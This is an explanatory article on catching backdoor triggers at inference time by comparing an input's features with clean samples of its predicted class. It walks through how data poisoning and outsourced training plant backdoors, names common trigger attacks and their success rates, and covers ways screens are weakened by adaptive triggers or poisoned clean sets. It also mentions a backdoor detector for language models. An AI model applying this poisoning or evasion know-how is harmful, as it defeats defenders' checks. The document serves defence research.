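# Detecting Backdoor Triggers at Inference Time by Comparing an Input's Features with Clean Samples

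## Backdoors, triggers and the screening of inputs at run time

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives the output the attacker wants when an input has a certain pattern or property, called the trigger. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, where the backdoor usually makes the model assign any picture with the trigger to a class the attacker chose in advance.

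A defender can protect such a classifier by checking every input as it arrives. The defender notes the class the model predicted, takes a few trustworthy samples of that class, and measures how similar the input is to them in the features that a neural network computes. If the similarity is low, the input probably carries a trigger.

Suppose a company replaces its door badges with a face-recognition model that has one class for each employee, including an administrator who may enter every room. The model has a backdoor that makes it identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as the administrator. Li, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *NTD*, use almost the same example, with sunglasses or earrings, to motivate a detector of the kind just described. The example is fairly realistic, because Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*,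 had already built such a backdoor and tested it with real glasses on real people.

### From an image to a class

The face-recognition model is a neural network, a chain of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The first layer receives the pixel values of the photograph. Every layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a list of offsets called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function φ to each result. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write this as

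aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where aᵢ is the list of activations that layer i produces and a₀ is the image itself. A final step turns the activations of the last hidden layer into one probability per class, and the model outputs the class with the highest probability. The weights and biases come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts them until the model's predictions on a large set of labelled images lie close to the labels.

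A feature vector is the list of activations that a layer produces for an input. Detectors often use the penultimate layer, the one just before the class scores. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. Two photographs of the same employee should therefore have similar feature vectors at the penultimate layer, even if the lighting differs so much that their pixels hardly match.

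A trigger has to act somewhere along this chain. In a backdoored traffic-sign model, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the image for local patterns) that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) describe the general case in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*. The model relies mainly on facial features to identify the administrator in a clean photograph, but on features of the glasses when it labels an intern wearing them as the administrator. A detector can try to measure this difference in the features behind the same label. The further assumption that the difference stays measurable inside the backdoored model is known as latent separability.

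### How a backdoor gets into a model

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. An insider, or anyone else who can contribute images, adds pictures of various people wearing the glasses to the training set, all labeled "administrator". The model then learns to associate the glasses with that label, as it would learn any other pattern.

Very few poisoned images are enough to plant a backdoor. Chen and colleagues worked with about 600,000 face images of 1,283 people. With 57 poisoned images showing a pair of purple sunglasses, the model classified about 90% of test faces as the target person when the same sunglasses were pasted on. Its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, against 97.83% for a model trained without poison, and other glasses never triggered the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a paper on removing backdoors, reproduces the sunglasses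 attack with a model that reached 97.8% accuracy on clean inputs and a backdoor success rate of 100%.

Physical glasses worked less consistently. Five people wore sunglasses and reading glasses in front of a camera, at five angles each. With the sunglasses, two of the five passed as the target in every photograph once the training set held 40 poisoned images, but the other three did not, even with 200. With the reading glasses, at least one in five of each person's photographs succeeded after 80 poisoned images, which is enough to be a security risk for a door that allows several attempts.

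The other main route for a backdoor is an outsourced model. Many users lack the computing power to train a large network, so they hand the job to a third party or download a trained model and adapt it. A malicious trainer can then change the data, the training procedure or the weights directly. A careful user will test the delivered model on images the trainer never saw, but the model passes because those images contain no triggers. Gu and colleagues built a backdoored traffic-sign classifier whose average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained model. It nevertheless classified more than 90% of stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. When they stuck an ordinary Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

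Retraining the model for a new task did not reliably remove the backdoor. After the same researchers adapted their American model to Swedish traffic signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A model without a backdoor, adapted in the same way, scored 72.7% on clean images and 70.2% on images with the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a more recent survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also covers attacks on models that are already trained, including some that can activate a backdoor by flipping a single bit of the stored weights.

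In all these cases, the defender has a suspect model, a deployed classifier that may contain a backdoor. The defender cannot tell from its accuracy on clean data whether it does.

### Source classes and target classes

The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to output, here the administrator. The source class is the class the triggered input truly belongs to. If an intern puts on the glasses, the source class is the intern's identity.

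In a source-agnostic backdoor, the trigger works from every source class, so the glasses make the model identify any employee as the administrator. A source-specific backdoor responds only to source classes the attacker chooses, so the glasses might work only for the three people on the night shift. Li and colleagues point out that most defences of the time failed against source-specific backdoors. Many of those defences look for a pattern strong enough to override everything else in the image, which a source-specific trigger is not. Attackers can also give each source class its own target. In one of the *BadNets* experiments on handwritten digits, the trigger raised each digit's predicted label by one.

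### What the attacks look like

The same handful of attacks turns up in nearly every evaluation of a backdoor detector.

- BadNets, named after the paper by Gu and colleagues, uses a small visible patch, such as a bright square in the corner of the image or a sticker on a sign.
- The blended attack, from Chen and colleagues, lays a second picture faintly over the whole image. A cartoon figure blended in this way looks like a watermark, while random noise of the same strength is much harder to notice.
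- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, adds nothing to the image but bends it slightly, as if someone had printed it on rubber and pulled. In an inspection test, people failed to recognise 38.6% of the warped images as altered, against at most 8.7% for four older attacks.
- ISSBA, the invisible sample-specific attack of Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, adds noise that the eye cannot see and that differs from image to image.
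- IAD, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, also gives every image its own trigger, but a visible one. A trigger made for one image rarely works on another: with mismatched triggers, the backdoored models still classified between 88% and 97% of images correctly, depending on the dataset.

Sample-specific attacks undermined earlier defences. The ISSBA paper argues that the mainstream defences of the time all relied on every poisoned image sharing a single trigger, which a defender could reconstruct or recognise. Comparing an input with clean samples of its predicted class does not require searching for the trigger, so this objection does not apply to it.

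The term "clean-label" describes what the attacker does to the training set more than how a triggered input looks at run time. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned training images have labels that look right, so someone checking the data sees birds labelled as birds. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) developed the idea in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* because the mislabelled images in earlier attacks were easy to spot. The trigger can be an ordinary patch, such as the small square from BadNets that Jebreel and colleagues used in their clean-label test attack. Clean-label attacks used to need much more poisoned data than other attacks, but this is no longer always true. In *Checkerboard* (2026), an attack with 20 poisoned images, or 0.04% of the training set of CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes), had a success rate of up to 95.72%.

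A clean-image attack falsifies training labels without altering any images. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a training set in which every picture taken on a cloudy day is labelled as the target class, so that cloudy weather becomes the trigger. An attacker can then use a picture that already has the chosen feature or add the feature to one. Early versions tended to reduce the model's accuracy noticeably, which could reveal the attack. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, reached a success rate of 97.9% on CIFAR-10 while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point.

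### Where a defence can act

Nguyen and Tran divide defences by whether they act on the training data, on the finished model, or on single inputs once the model is in use. In the office example, the company could search the training photographs for suspicious ones, examine or repair the model before connecting it to the door, or check each photograph the door camera takes.

Data filtering requires the training data, which a customer who buys a finished model often does not have. Inspecting or repairing a model can take expertise and computing power, and Li and colleagues observe that a user with plenty of both would have had little reason to outsource the training. Screening inputs requires less, since the defender needs only the model's prediction, a small set of trusted samples and some method of comparison. Some screens disturb the input and check whether the prediction changes. The screens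 discussed here compare feature vectors, which can come from the suspect model or from a separately obtained reference model that should not react to a trigger it never learned (a claim known as non-transferability).

Jebreel and colleagues liken such a screen to a firewall that can identify, block and trace malicious inputs. The comparison also fits the screen's limits, because it blocks one use of the backdoor without removing it. The model's weights do not change, so the next person wearing the glasses will trigger the backdoor again and will be let in if the screen misses them. Anyone who copies the model without the screen also copies the backdoor. A lack of alarms does not prove that a model is clean, since it may only mean that nobody has presented a trigger yet. Abbasi and colleagues add that run-time screening causes delay and false alarms, and warn that triggers adapted to each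 input can get around some run-time checks.

### Measuring the attack and the screen

Two numbers describe a backdoored model without any defence. Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that end up in the target class. Turner and colleagues count only inputs that do not belong to the target class to begin with:

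ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where f is the model, T adds the trigger to an input x, y is the true class of x and t is the target class. The condition after the bar is easy to overlook, and the formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues omits it. On a test set with ten equally large classes, a perfectly accurate model that ignored the trigger altogether would then score an ASR of 10% instead of zero.

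A screen can wrongly flag a clean input, which in the office means stopping an employee who has done nothing wrong, or it can let a triggered input through. Papers on access control call these errors false rejection and false acceptance, respectively. Much of the machine-learning literature uses the terms true and false positives, where a positive is an input that the screen flags.

| Measure | The same quantity under another name | What it counts |
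|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate (FRR) | False positive rate (FPR) | Clean inputs that the screen flags, as a share of all clean inputs |
| False acceptance rate (FAR) | 1 − true positive rate (TPR) | Triggered inputs that the screen lets through, as a share of all triggered inputs |
| Clean accuracy | Main accuracy, standard test accuracy | Clean inputs that the model classifies correctly, as a share of all clean inputs |
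| Attack success rate (ASR) | Backdoor success rate | Triggered inputs that the model puts in the target class, as a share of all triggered inputs |

A TPR of 98% is thus an FAR of 2%. A stricter screen lowers the FAR but raises the FRR, because it catches more triggers and also stops more honest people. Most alarms can be false even when the FRR is low. Suppose 10,000 people pass the door camera and ten of them wear the glasses. With an FRR of 1% and an FAR of 2%, the screen stops about 100 honest employees and nearly all of the ten attackers, so only about one alarm in eleven is real.

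The FAR is also hard to interpret without the ASR. Some triggered inputs fail even without a detector, as when the intern puts on the glasses and the model still recognises the intern. Such an input resembles clean photographs of its predicted class, because that class is correct, so a screen based on comparison will usually accept it. The attack has failed, but an evaluation that counts every triggered input will still record a false acceptance. This can make a detector look worse than it is when the attack is weak, though it hardly matters when the ASR is near 100%.

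## How an input is compared with clean samples of its predicted class

Li and colleagues call their detector NTD, short for non-transferability enabled backdoor detection. In a November 2021 preprint, they tested it on face recognition, traffic signs and pictures of animals. In September 2023 they published a journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, with four tasks instead of three.

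Apart from the suspect model, the defender needs a clean set with a few samples of every class, and a reference model. The reference model can come from a reputable party or an open platform such as GitHub or Kaggle, and the defender keeps the choice private. It should suit the task. For example, a company's door camera needs a reference model trained on faces. That model need not have been trained on the company's employees, because the detector uses only its feature vectors, not its class predictions.

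### From the prediction to the alarm

For every input x, the detector goes through the same five steps.

1. The suspect model predicts a class z for x.
2. The detector draws n samples at random from the clean samples of class z. These are the comparison set, s₁ to sₙ.
3. The reference model computes a penultimate-layer feature vector for x and for each of the n samples.
4. The detector measures the similarity between the vector of x and each of the other n vectors, and averages the results.
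5. If the average is below a threshold τ, which the defender has set beforehand with clean samples, the detector flags x.

With F(x) for the feature vector of x and sim for the measure of similarity, the similarity score is

S(x) = (1/n) · [ sim(F(x), F(s₁)) + … + sim(F(x), F(sₙ)) ],

and the detector flags x if S(x) < τ.

A trigger helps the attacker only if it changes the predicted class, which also determines which samples the detector fetches. When the intern puts on the glasses, the suspect model predicts "administrator", so the detector fetches photographs of the administrator. The reference model has never learned to associate the glasses with anyone, so its features should still describe the intern's face. That face does not look much like the administrator's, so the score is low and the door stays shut. Without the glasses, the suspect model predicts the intern's own class, the detector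 fetches photographs of the intern, and the score is high.

The detector therefore treats the suspect model's prediction only as a claim to check. Checking whether a photograph shows one particular person is easier than finding the right person among hundreds, which is part of why a general-purpose network can do it without further training. The kind of trigger makes no difference to this check, because a yellow square, a slight warp of the whole image and a trigger that works only for the night shift all cause step 2 to retrieve samples of the wrong class.

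The procedure requires images of the same class to resemble each other more than images of different classes do. The score reflects similarity within a class when a clean input is classified correctly, and similarity between classes when a trigger succeeds. The threshold has to separate these two kinds of score, which is harder when the source and target classes look alike, as with two brothers or two speed-limit signs that differ in one digit. An attacker who can choose both classes could exploit this.

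Ordinary misclassification can also cause an alarm. If the suspect model mistakes one employee for another without a trigger, the detector again fetches photographs of the wrong person and will probably flag the input. Stopping that person may be useful at a door, but an evaluation that treats every clean input alike counts it as a false rejection. A suspect model that often misclassifies clean inputs will therefore tend to raise the FRR, however good the reference model is.

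### Three measures of similarity

Li and colleagues tried three measures at step 4: cosine similarity, the Pearson correlation and the Tanimoto coefficient. Each takes two lists of d numbers, u and v, and returns a number that is higher when the lists are more similar.

Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow from the origin and measures the angle between the two arrows:

cos(u, v) = Σuᵢvᵢ / ( √Σuᵢ² · √Σvᵢ² ).

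The sums run over all d features. The numerator is the dot product, which is large when both vectors have high values in the same positions. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, so doubling every number in u doesn't change the result. The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

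The Pearson correlation is

r(u, v) = Σ(uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / ( √Σ(uᵢ − ū)² · √Σ(vᵢ − v̄)² ),

where ū is the mean of the d numbers in u and v̄ is the mean of those in v. Statisticians mostly use it to relate two variables, such as height and weight, across many people. Here the two "variables" are two images, and the features take the place of the people. A high correlation means that the features with above-average values in one image tend to have above-average values in the other. The mean in the formula is the mean within a single vector. It has nothing to do with the average of one feature over many images, which some other methods subtract.

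Subtracting ū from every entry of u and v̄ from every entry of v, then applying the cosine formula to the results, gives the Pearson formula. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (Van Dongen and Enright, 2012) describes the Pearson correlation as the cosine of centred data. *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure* (Egghe and Leydesdorff, 2009) describes the same step geometrically, as moving the origin to the vectors' means before measuring the angle. Adding the same constant to every feature of an image therefore leaves its Pearson correlations unchanged but alters its cosine similarities.

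The Tanimoto coefficient began as a way to compare sets. *Tanimoto Random Features for Scalable Molecular Machine Learning* (2023), a paper on comparing molecules, gives the Jaccard index as another name for it. For two sets, it is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in both together. The usual extension to lists of numbers, as Egghe and Leydesdorff give it, is

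T(u, v) = Σuᵢvᵢ / ( Σuᵢ² + Σvᵢ² − Σuᵢvᵢ ).

If every entry is 0 or 1, the numerator counts the positions where both vectors have a one and the denominator counts the positions where at least one does, so the formula reduces to the definition for sets. Unlike cosine similarity, the Tanimoto coefficient depends on the vectors' lengths. For example, a vector and its double have a cosine of 1 but a Tanimoto coefficient of 2/3. Egghe and Leydesdorff note that T = cos/(2 − cos) for vectors of equal length, so either value determines the other.

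### A worked example

Suppose the reference model computes only four features, and its vector for the photograph of the intern wearing the glasses is (4, 1, 0, 3). The suspect model predicts "administrator", so the detector draws three photographs of the administrator, with the vectors (1, 4, 3, 0), (0, 3, 4, 1) and (1, 3, 4, 0). If the prediction had been right, the detector would have used a clean photograph of the intern, which has the vector (3, 1, 0, 4).

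In the first comparison, (4, 1, 0, 3) and (1, 4, 3, 0) both have a mean of 2. Subtracting 2 from each entry gives (2, −1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, 1, −2). The products of the matching entries are all −2 and add up to −8. The squared entries of each centred vector add up to 10, so the Pearson correlation is −8/(√10 · √10) = −0.8. The cosine uses the original vectors, which have a dot product of 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. Each vector's squared entries add up to 26, so the cosine is 8/26, or about 0.31.

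| Sample | Pearson | Cosine | Tanimoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator (1, 4, 3, 0) | −0.8 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Administrator (0, 3, 4, 1) | −1.0 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Administrator (1, 3, 4, 0) | −0.9 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Average for the administrator | −0.9 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Intern (3, 1, 0, 4) | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Here, any of the three measures would expose the intern with a threshold of, for instance, 0.5. For the administrator, however, the Pearson correlation is strongly negative, while the cosine stays above zero even for (0, 3, 4, 1), which is the exact opposite of the input after the means are subtracted.

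The cosine stays positive because none of the features is negative. Many networks use a function φ that replaces every negative number with zero, so their activations are zero or more. Every product uᵢvᵢ and their sum are then also zero or more, so the cosine cannot be negative. It would be zero only if the two images had no active feature in common, which is rare when a layer has hundreds of features. Subtracting the mean makes the below-average features negative, so the Pearson correlation can range from −1 to 1.

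Egghe and Leydesdorff worked out the exact relation between the two measures. Let a be the sum of the entries of u divided by the length of u, and b the same for v. For non-negative vectors, then,

r = d / ( √(d − a²) · √(d − b²) ) · ( cos − ab/d ).

A Pearson correlation of zero thus corresponds to a cosine of ab/d, which is always above zero. In the example, all the vectors have the same sum and length, so the formula simplifies to r = 2.6 · (cos − 0.615). Two images with uncorrelated features would have a cosine of 0.615, which someone used to correlations might take for a fairly good match. In real data, a and b vary from image to image, so no fixed formula converts a threshold for one measure into a threshold for the other, and the defender has to set each threshold separately.

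The example also shows a problem in the preprint. Its formula for the Tanimoto coefficient has √Σuᵢ² and √Σvᵢ² in the denominator, where the standard one has Σuᵢ² and Σvᵢ². *An Accurate Tool for Uncovering Cancer Subtypes by Fast Kernel Learning Method*, a paper on medical data, also gives the Tanimoto coefficient without the square roots. With the roots, the input above has a similarity of 8/(5.10 + 5.10 − 8), or about 3.6, to the administrator's first photograph and 25/(5.10 + 5.10 − 25), or about −1.7, to the intern's own photograph, so a detector that used this formula would let the attacker in and stop the honest intern.

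For vectors of length 1, however, the roots change nothing, since the square root of 1 is 1. Some networks scale their output to that length. *Face Recognition with FaceNet in Keras* (2018), a developer's tutorial, describes this final step in FaceNet, a face-recognition network. The preprint does not mention whether its features were scaled this way. Since the Tanimoto coefficient did well in the preprint's tests, either they were scaled or the roots are a mistake in the printed formula. The standard version works in both cases, so it is the safer choice for implementing the detector.

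### How much the choice of measure matters

Li and colleagues compared the three measures on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. The FAR was between 0 and 0.1% for all three, so at most about one triggered input in a thousand went undetected. This is good evidence that the detector does not depend on one particular formula, but weaker evidence that the three measures are equally good, because error rates this close to zero leave little room for a difference to appear.

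Information scientists have had a similar debate about how to measure the similarity between two authors from the papers that cite them. Egghe and Leydesdorff recount that one side considered the differences between Pearson and cosine too small to matter in practice. They think the differences may often be negligible, but that nobody can tell in advance. Small changes to the worked example show when the differences would matter.

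For instance, adding 10 to all four features of every image doesn't change the Pearson correlations, but it raises the average cosine with the administrator's photographs from 0.27 to 0.97 and the cosine with the intern's own photograph from 0.96 to 0.998. The intern's photograph still scores higher, but the threshold now has to fit into a gap of 0.03, which ordinary variation between photographs could easily fill. Cosine similarity is therefore risky when all features share a large positive offset.

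Research on text gives some support to this. *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* (2019) studies word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The values in each vector average close to zero, so cosine and Pearson are practically the same. *Correlations between Word Vector Sets* (2019) compares whole sentences by combining their word vectors. Averaging the vectors keeps the mean near zero, and the two measures performed almost identically. Taking the largest value in each position shifts the mean away from zero, and Pearson then agreed considerably better with human judgements of how similar two sentences were. These experiments did not involve backdoors, but the arithmetic is the same for any vector.

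Zeros shared by two vectors bring their Pearson correlation closer to their cosine, because they pull both means toward zero. Such zeros are common, since a feature that responds to beards or hats will be zero in many photographs. If every vector in the example gets four extra zeros, the cosines do not change, but the average Pearson correlation with the administrator's photographs rises from −0.9 to about −0.06. The correlation with the intern's own photograph rises only from 0.90 to 0.94. A real feature vector may have hundreds of entries, many of them zero, so triggered inputs will probably have correlations around zero or somewhat above, not near −0.9.

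None of the three measures works well when a single feature is very large in every image. If a fifth feature always has the value 40, the input's average Pearson correlation is 0.98 with the administrator's photographs and 0.999 with the intern's. *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* reports that heavy outliers of this sort made the Pearson correlation less reliable for one popular set of word vectors. The Spearman correlation, which replaces each value with its rank before applying the Pearson formula, limits the influence of such a feature.

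Some detectors use a distance instead of a similarity and flag inputs whose distance is high. One minus the similarity can serve as the distance. Van Dongen and Enright show that it is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, because its value between two points can be greater than the sum of its values between each of them and a third point. This matters for some search algorithms, but not for a detector that only compares an average with a threshold.

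### The number of samples and the time per input

More samples make the score steadier. Suppose a new, trigger-free photograph of the administrator is compared with three clean ones. Two have a similarity of 0.8 to it, but the third was taken in bad light and has a similarity of only 0.1, so the average is 0.57. With four good photographs and the bad one, the average would be 0.66. The variation from the random draw shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, as long as the clean set is large enough for the draws to be nearly independent. Going from three samples to five reduces this variation by about 23%, and going from five to twenty halves it. Extra samples will not help if the new photograph is badly lit, since it will look unlike all of them.

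Li and colleagues tested comparison sets of three, four and five samples. Sets of this size are practical for a user who has only a few trustworthy pictures per class.

A larger set mainly adds processing time. In the basic procedure, the reference model processes n + 1 images for every input, including n clean samples that it may have processed many times before. Li and colleagues therefore also describe a version that computes the clean samples' feature vectors once and stores them in a look-up table, so the reference model processes only the new input at run time. With n = 20, this reduced the delay from 0.776 to 0.058 seconds.

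Storing the features saves roughly 0.036 seconds for each of the 20 samples. At that rate, a set of three samples without stored features would take about 0.17 seconds, which is probably acceptable at a door but not in a car that has to read traffic signs. The table of stored features takes up little space. FaceNet's feature vectors in the tutorial's main description have 128 numbers, so 20 samples for each of 1,000 people would need about 10 megabytes at four bytes per number. The defender has to recompute the table after switching reference models, because features from different networks are not comparable.

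With cosine similarity, a defender who always uses the same comparison set can simplify the procedure further by storing one vector per class. This vector is the average of the n sample vectors after each is scaled to length 1. Its dot product with the input's vector, also scaled to length 1, equals the average similarity over the n samples. The same shortcut works for the Pearson correlation after subtracting each vector's mean, but not for the Tanimoto coefficient, whose denominator is different for every pair. Averaging similarities therefore amounts to comparing the input with a kind of average member of its predicted class, though the shortcut saves little time once the features are in a table.

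### A similar comparison against adversarial examples

*CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) uses a Pearson correlation with a representative of the predicted class to detect adversarial examples rather than backdoors. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered very slightly, usually by calculation, so that an ordinary model misclassifies it. Nobody has tampered with the model or planted a hidden trigger. Adversarial examples often also work on models other than the one they were designed for, so a separate reference model protects less against them than against backdoors. Debbi's detector uses the attacked model itself.

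The detector's vectors consist of each filter's contribution to the decision, not activations. To measure these contributions, the detector removes each filter (a unit that scans the image for one pattern) of the last convolutional layer in turn and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. For every class, Debbi chooses as the prototype the image that the model classifies with the highest confidence. The detector flags an input if its vector does not correlate well enough with the prototype's. This takes far more computation per input than NTD with stored features, because the end of the network has to run once for every filter.

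On CIFAR-10, with a threshold of 0.5, the detector passed 8,986 of 10,000 clean images, a false rejection rate (FRR) of about 10%. It also passed between 1,157 and 3,026 of 10,000 altered images, depending on the attack. However, many of the attacks had failed. The three targeted ones, which aim for a particular wrong class, each succeeded on fewer than 1,000 images. Most of the images the detector caught from these three attacks were therefore harmless, and the counts do not show how many successful ones it missed.

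The results on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, are easier to interpret because the attacks mostly worked. An image passed the check if its predicted class was among the five whose prototypes correlated best with it. A targeted version of PGD, a standard attack, fooled the model on 5,558 of 6,000 images, and only 855 of the 6,000 passed. But only 4,211 of 6,000 clean images passed, so the check would also reject about 30% of clean inputs. A single prototype may be too narrow a standard for a class whose members look very different. If so, it would be better to compare the input with several random samples of the class.

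## The clean samples and the threshold

The defender needs the clean set both to choose the threshold τ and to check each input, so a fault in that set can distort the threshold, the scores or both.

The set of clean samples can be fairly small. For their tests, Li and colleagues set aside 2,173 photographs of 79 people, 1,838 pictures of 57 traffic signs and 7,848 pictures of ten kinds of animals. That averages about 28 images per person, 32 per sign and 785 per kind of animal. The samples need to be free of triggers and correctly labelled, cover every class, and resemble the inputs the model will receive in use.

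### Triggers and wrong labels in the clean set

Suppose the company takes its clean set from the training photographs, and one of the administrator's 28 pictures is a poisoned one showing an intern in the glasses. A comparison set of three will include this picture about 11% of the time. When it does, and the same intern turns up in the glasses, one of the three similarities will be high, and the average may rise enough to open the door. The picture helps other attackers less, because it does not show their faces.

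The damage is greater if the administrator's class has its own threshold. For a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1%, the defender compares the administrator's pictures with each other many times and sets the threshold so that only 1% of the scores fall below it. The poisoned picture is under test in 1 of every 28 cases (3.6%), and it scores low every time because it shows the wrong person. Nearly all of the lowest 1% of scores will come from it. The threshold therefore falls among the scores that successful triggered inputs get, and the detector will miss many of those inputs. A picture misfiled by accident has the same effect.

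A clean-label poisoned picture, in which the administrator really is wearing the glasses, does little harm among the clean samples because it still shows the administrator's face. It is more dangerous if the detector takes its features from the suspect model, because the features of the glasses may then dominate and make every triggered input resemble the picture.

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested how well five other defences work when the clean set contains a few bad samples. The AUC in the table measures how well a detector separates two groups over all possible thresholds, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

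| Purpose of the defence | Bad samples in the clean set | Measure | Result with a clean set | Result with bad samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Share of poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| Finding backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | AUC | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Removing a backdoor (Neural Cleanse) | 30 of 1,000 | ASR after removal | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| Removing a backdoor (I-BAU) | 8 of 1,000 | ASR after removal | 12.58% | 81.82% |
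| Training despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

None of these defences compares an input's features with those of clean samples, so the figures do not apply directly to detectors that do. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, for example, retrain the suspect model on the clean set, and a few bad images can spoil the retraining. A detector that only averages similarities does not retrain the model, so a bad image should do little harm outside its own class.

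People can't reliably remove poisoned images by looking through them. In the same study, people were good at spotting poisoned images with wrong labels but still missed many. With clean-label poison, they did about as well as random selection, and several automated methods did worse. The tool introduced in the study looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other, which tends to separate clean from poisoned images. Under a wide range of attacks, every image it selected as clean was clean. A simpler option for the company in the door example is to take new photographs of its employees that no attacker has had a chance to alter.

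Bad samples scattered over many classes have a milder effect on a shared threshold. Suppose the defender has 1,000 scores from supposedly clean samples and sets the threshold so that ten fall below it. If five of those ten come from bad samples, only five of the 995 good samples fall below it, and the real FRR is about 0.5% instead of 1%. The detector raises fewer false alarms than planned but misses more triggered inputs, because the threshold is too low.

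Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found this pattern in outlier detection generally. In their image tests, they aimed for a 1% false alarm rate. When 5% of the reference data were outliers, the actual rate was 0.4%, and a threshold from purely clean data would have caught about twice as many outliers. When 1% were outliers, it would have caught 17% more.

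Discarding the most suspicious 5% of the reference data also removed unusual but legitimate samples, which raised the false alarm rate to 3.6%. Labelling the 50 most suspicious samples by hand and removing only the real outliers gave a false alarm rate of 0.8% and caught 79% more outliers than using the contaminated data. These results apply when bad samples tend to look unusual. An attacker could instead plant samples that score higher than most clean ones, but this would hardly move the threshold. If 50 of 1,000 samples were of this kind, a target false alarm rate of 1% would become about 1.05%.

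### Missing classes and changing conditions

The detector cannot check a prediction if it has no samples of the predicted class. When a new employee joins the company, the defender has to add photographs of that person before the detector can check predictions of that class. Until then, the door can either stay locked for everyone the model identifies as the new employee or open for all of them. If it opens, an attacker can target that class without being checked by the detector.

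Calibration needs slightly more samples than comparison does. If each image is compared with three others from its class, each class needs at least four images. Li and colleagues left out a traffic sign that had only two images and kept at least 11 images of every class for which they tested a separate threshold.

The clean set also has to match the conditions in which the system is used. If the company's photographs were taken in a studio but the door camera works in a dim corridor, honest employees will score lower than they did during calibration, and the FRR will rise.

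Evidence from other detectors suggests that such a mismatch can matter a great deal, though not always. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) argues that detectors with a small auxiliary dataset depend heavily on how closely it matches the suspect model's training data. One of its examples is *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024), which tries to reconstruct each image from its features and flags the image if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. With mismatched auxiliary data, this detector caught 89% of triggered inputs from one attack but only 7% from another. *BackdoorIDS* also attributes the 7% to the complexity of the images in that test, so the mismatch may not be the main cause.

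*DeDe* compared matched and mismatched data. Mismatched data raised the detection rate slightly for one attack, from 93.1% to 97.2%, and made no difference for another, which the detector caught every time. But for a third attack, BadCLIP, the detection rate fell from 85.0% to 72.1%, and the false positive rate rose from 14.9% to 27.9%. This detector trains a decoder, which probably makes it more sensitive to the choice of data than a plain comparison of features would be.

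A threshold can fail even when the scores still separate good inputs from bad ones. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. They set thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate on a curated collection of harmless prompts. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector's false positive rate was 12% to 27%, depending on the chatbot.

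*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in a backdoor detector for language models. The detector measures how often a large model accepts words proposed by a small, trusted model, because a triggered backdoor usually makes the large model reject more of them. On clean inputs, the average acceptance rate ranged from 0.68 for summaries of news articles to 0.83 for mathematics problems, so a threshold that suits one task would be wrong for the other. The detector could still tell clean from triggered inputs, with an AUC of at least 0.96 on three of the four tasks and 0.87 on summaries.

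Wen and colleagues recommend recalibrating on recent traffic. For the door, that means replacing old photographs and resetting the threshold after the light or the camera changes. But recent traffic may include triggered inputs, which would lower the threshold. Using only inputs that passed the screen leaves out the honest employees who scored lowest, so the next threshold will be a little too high. If the company repeats this every month, the door will gradually reject more and more people. It is safer to have someone check the identity of the people in the new photographs, including those the detector stopped.

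### Reading a threshold from two distributions

Li and colleagues need no triggered samples to choose the threshold. They pick a clean sample at random, compare it with n other samples of its own class, and average the results to get one intra-class score. They then compare the same sample with n samples of a different class to get one inter-class score. They repeat this 1,000 times to get a distribution of each kind of score.

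Intra-class scores stand in for clean inputs, and inter-class scores for triggered ones. For any threshold τ, the expected error rates are

FRR = Pr[ S_intra < τ ] and FAR = Pr[ S_inter ≥ τ ].

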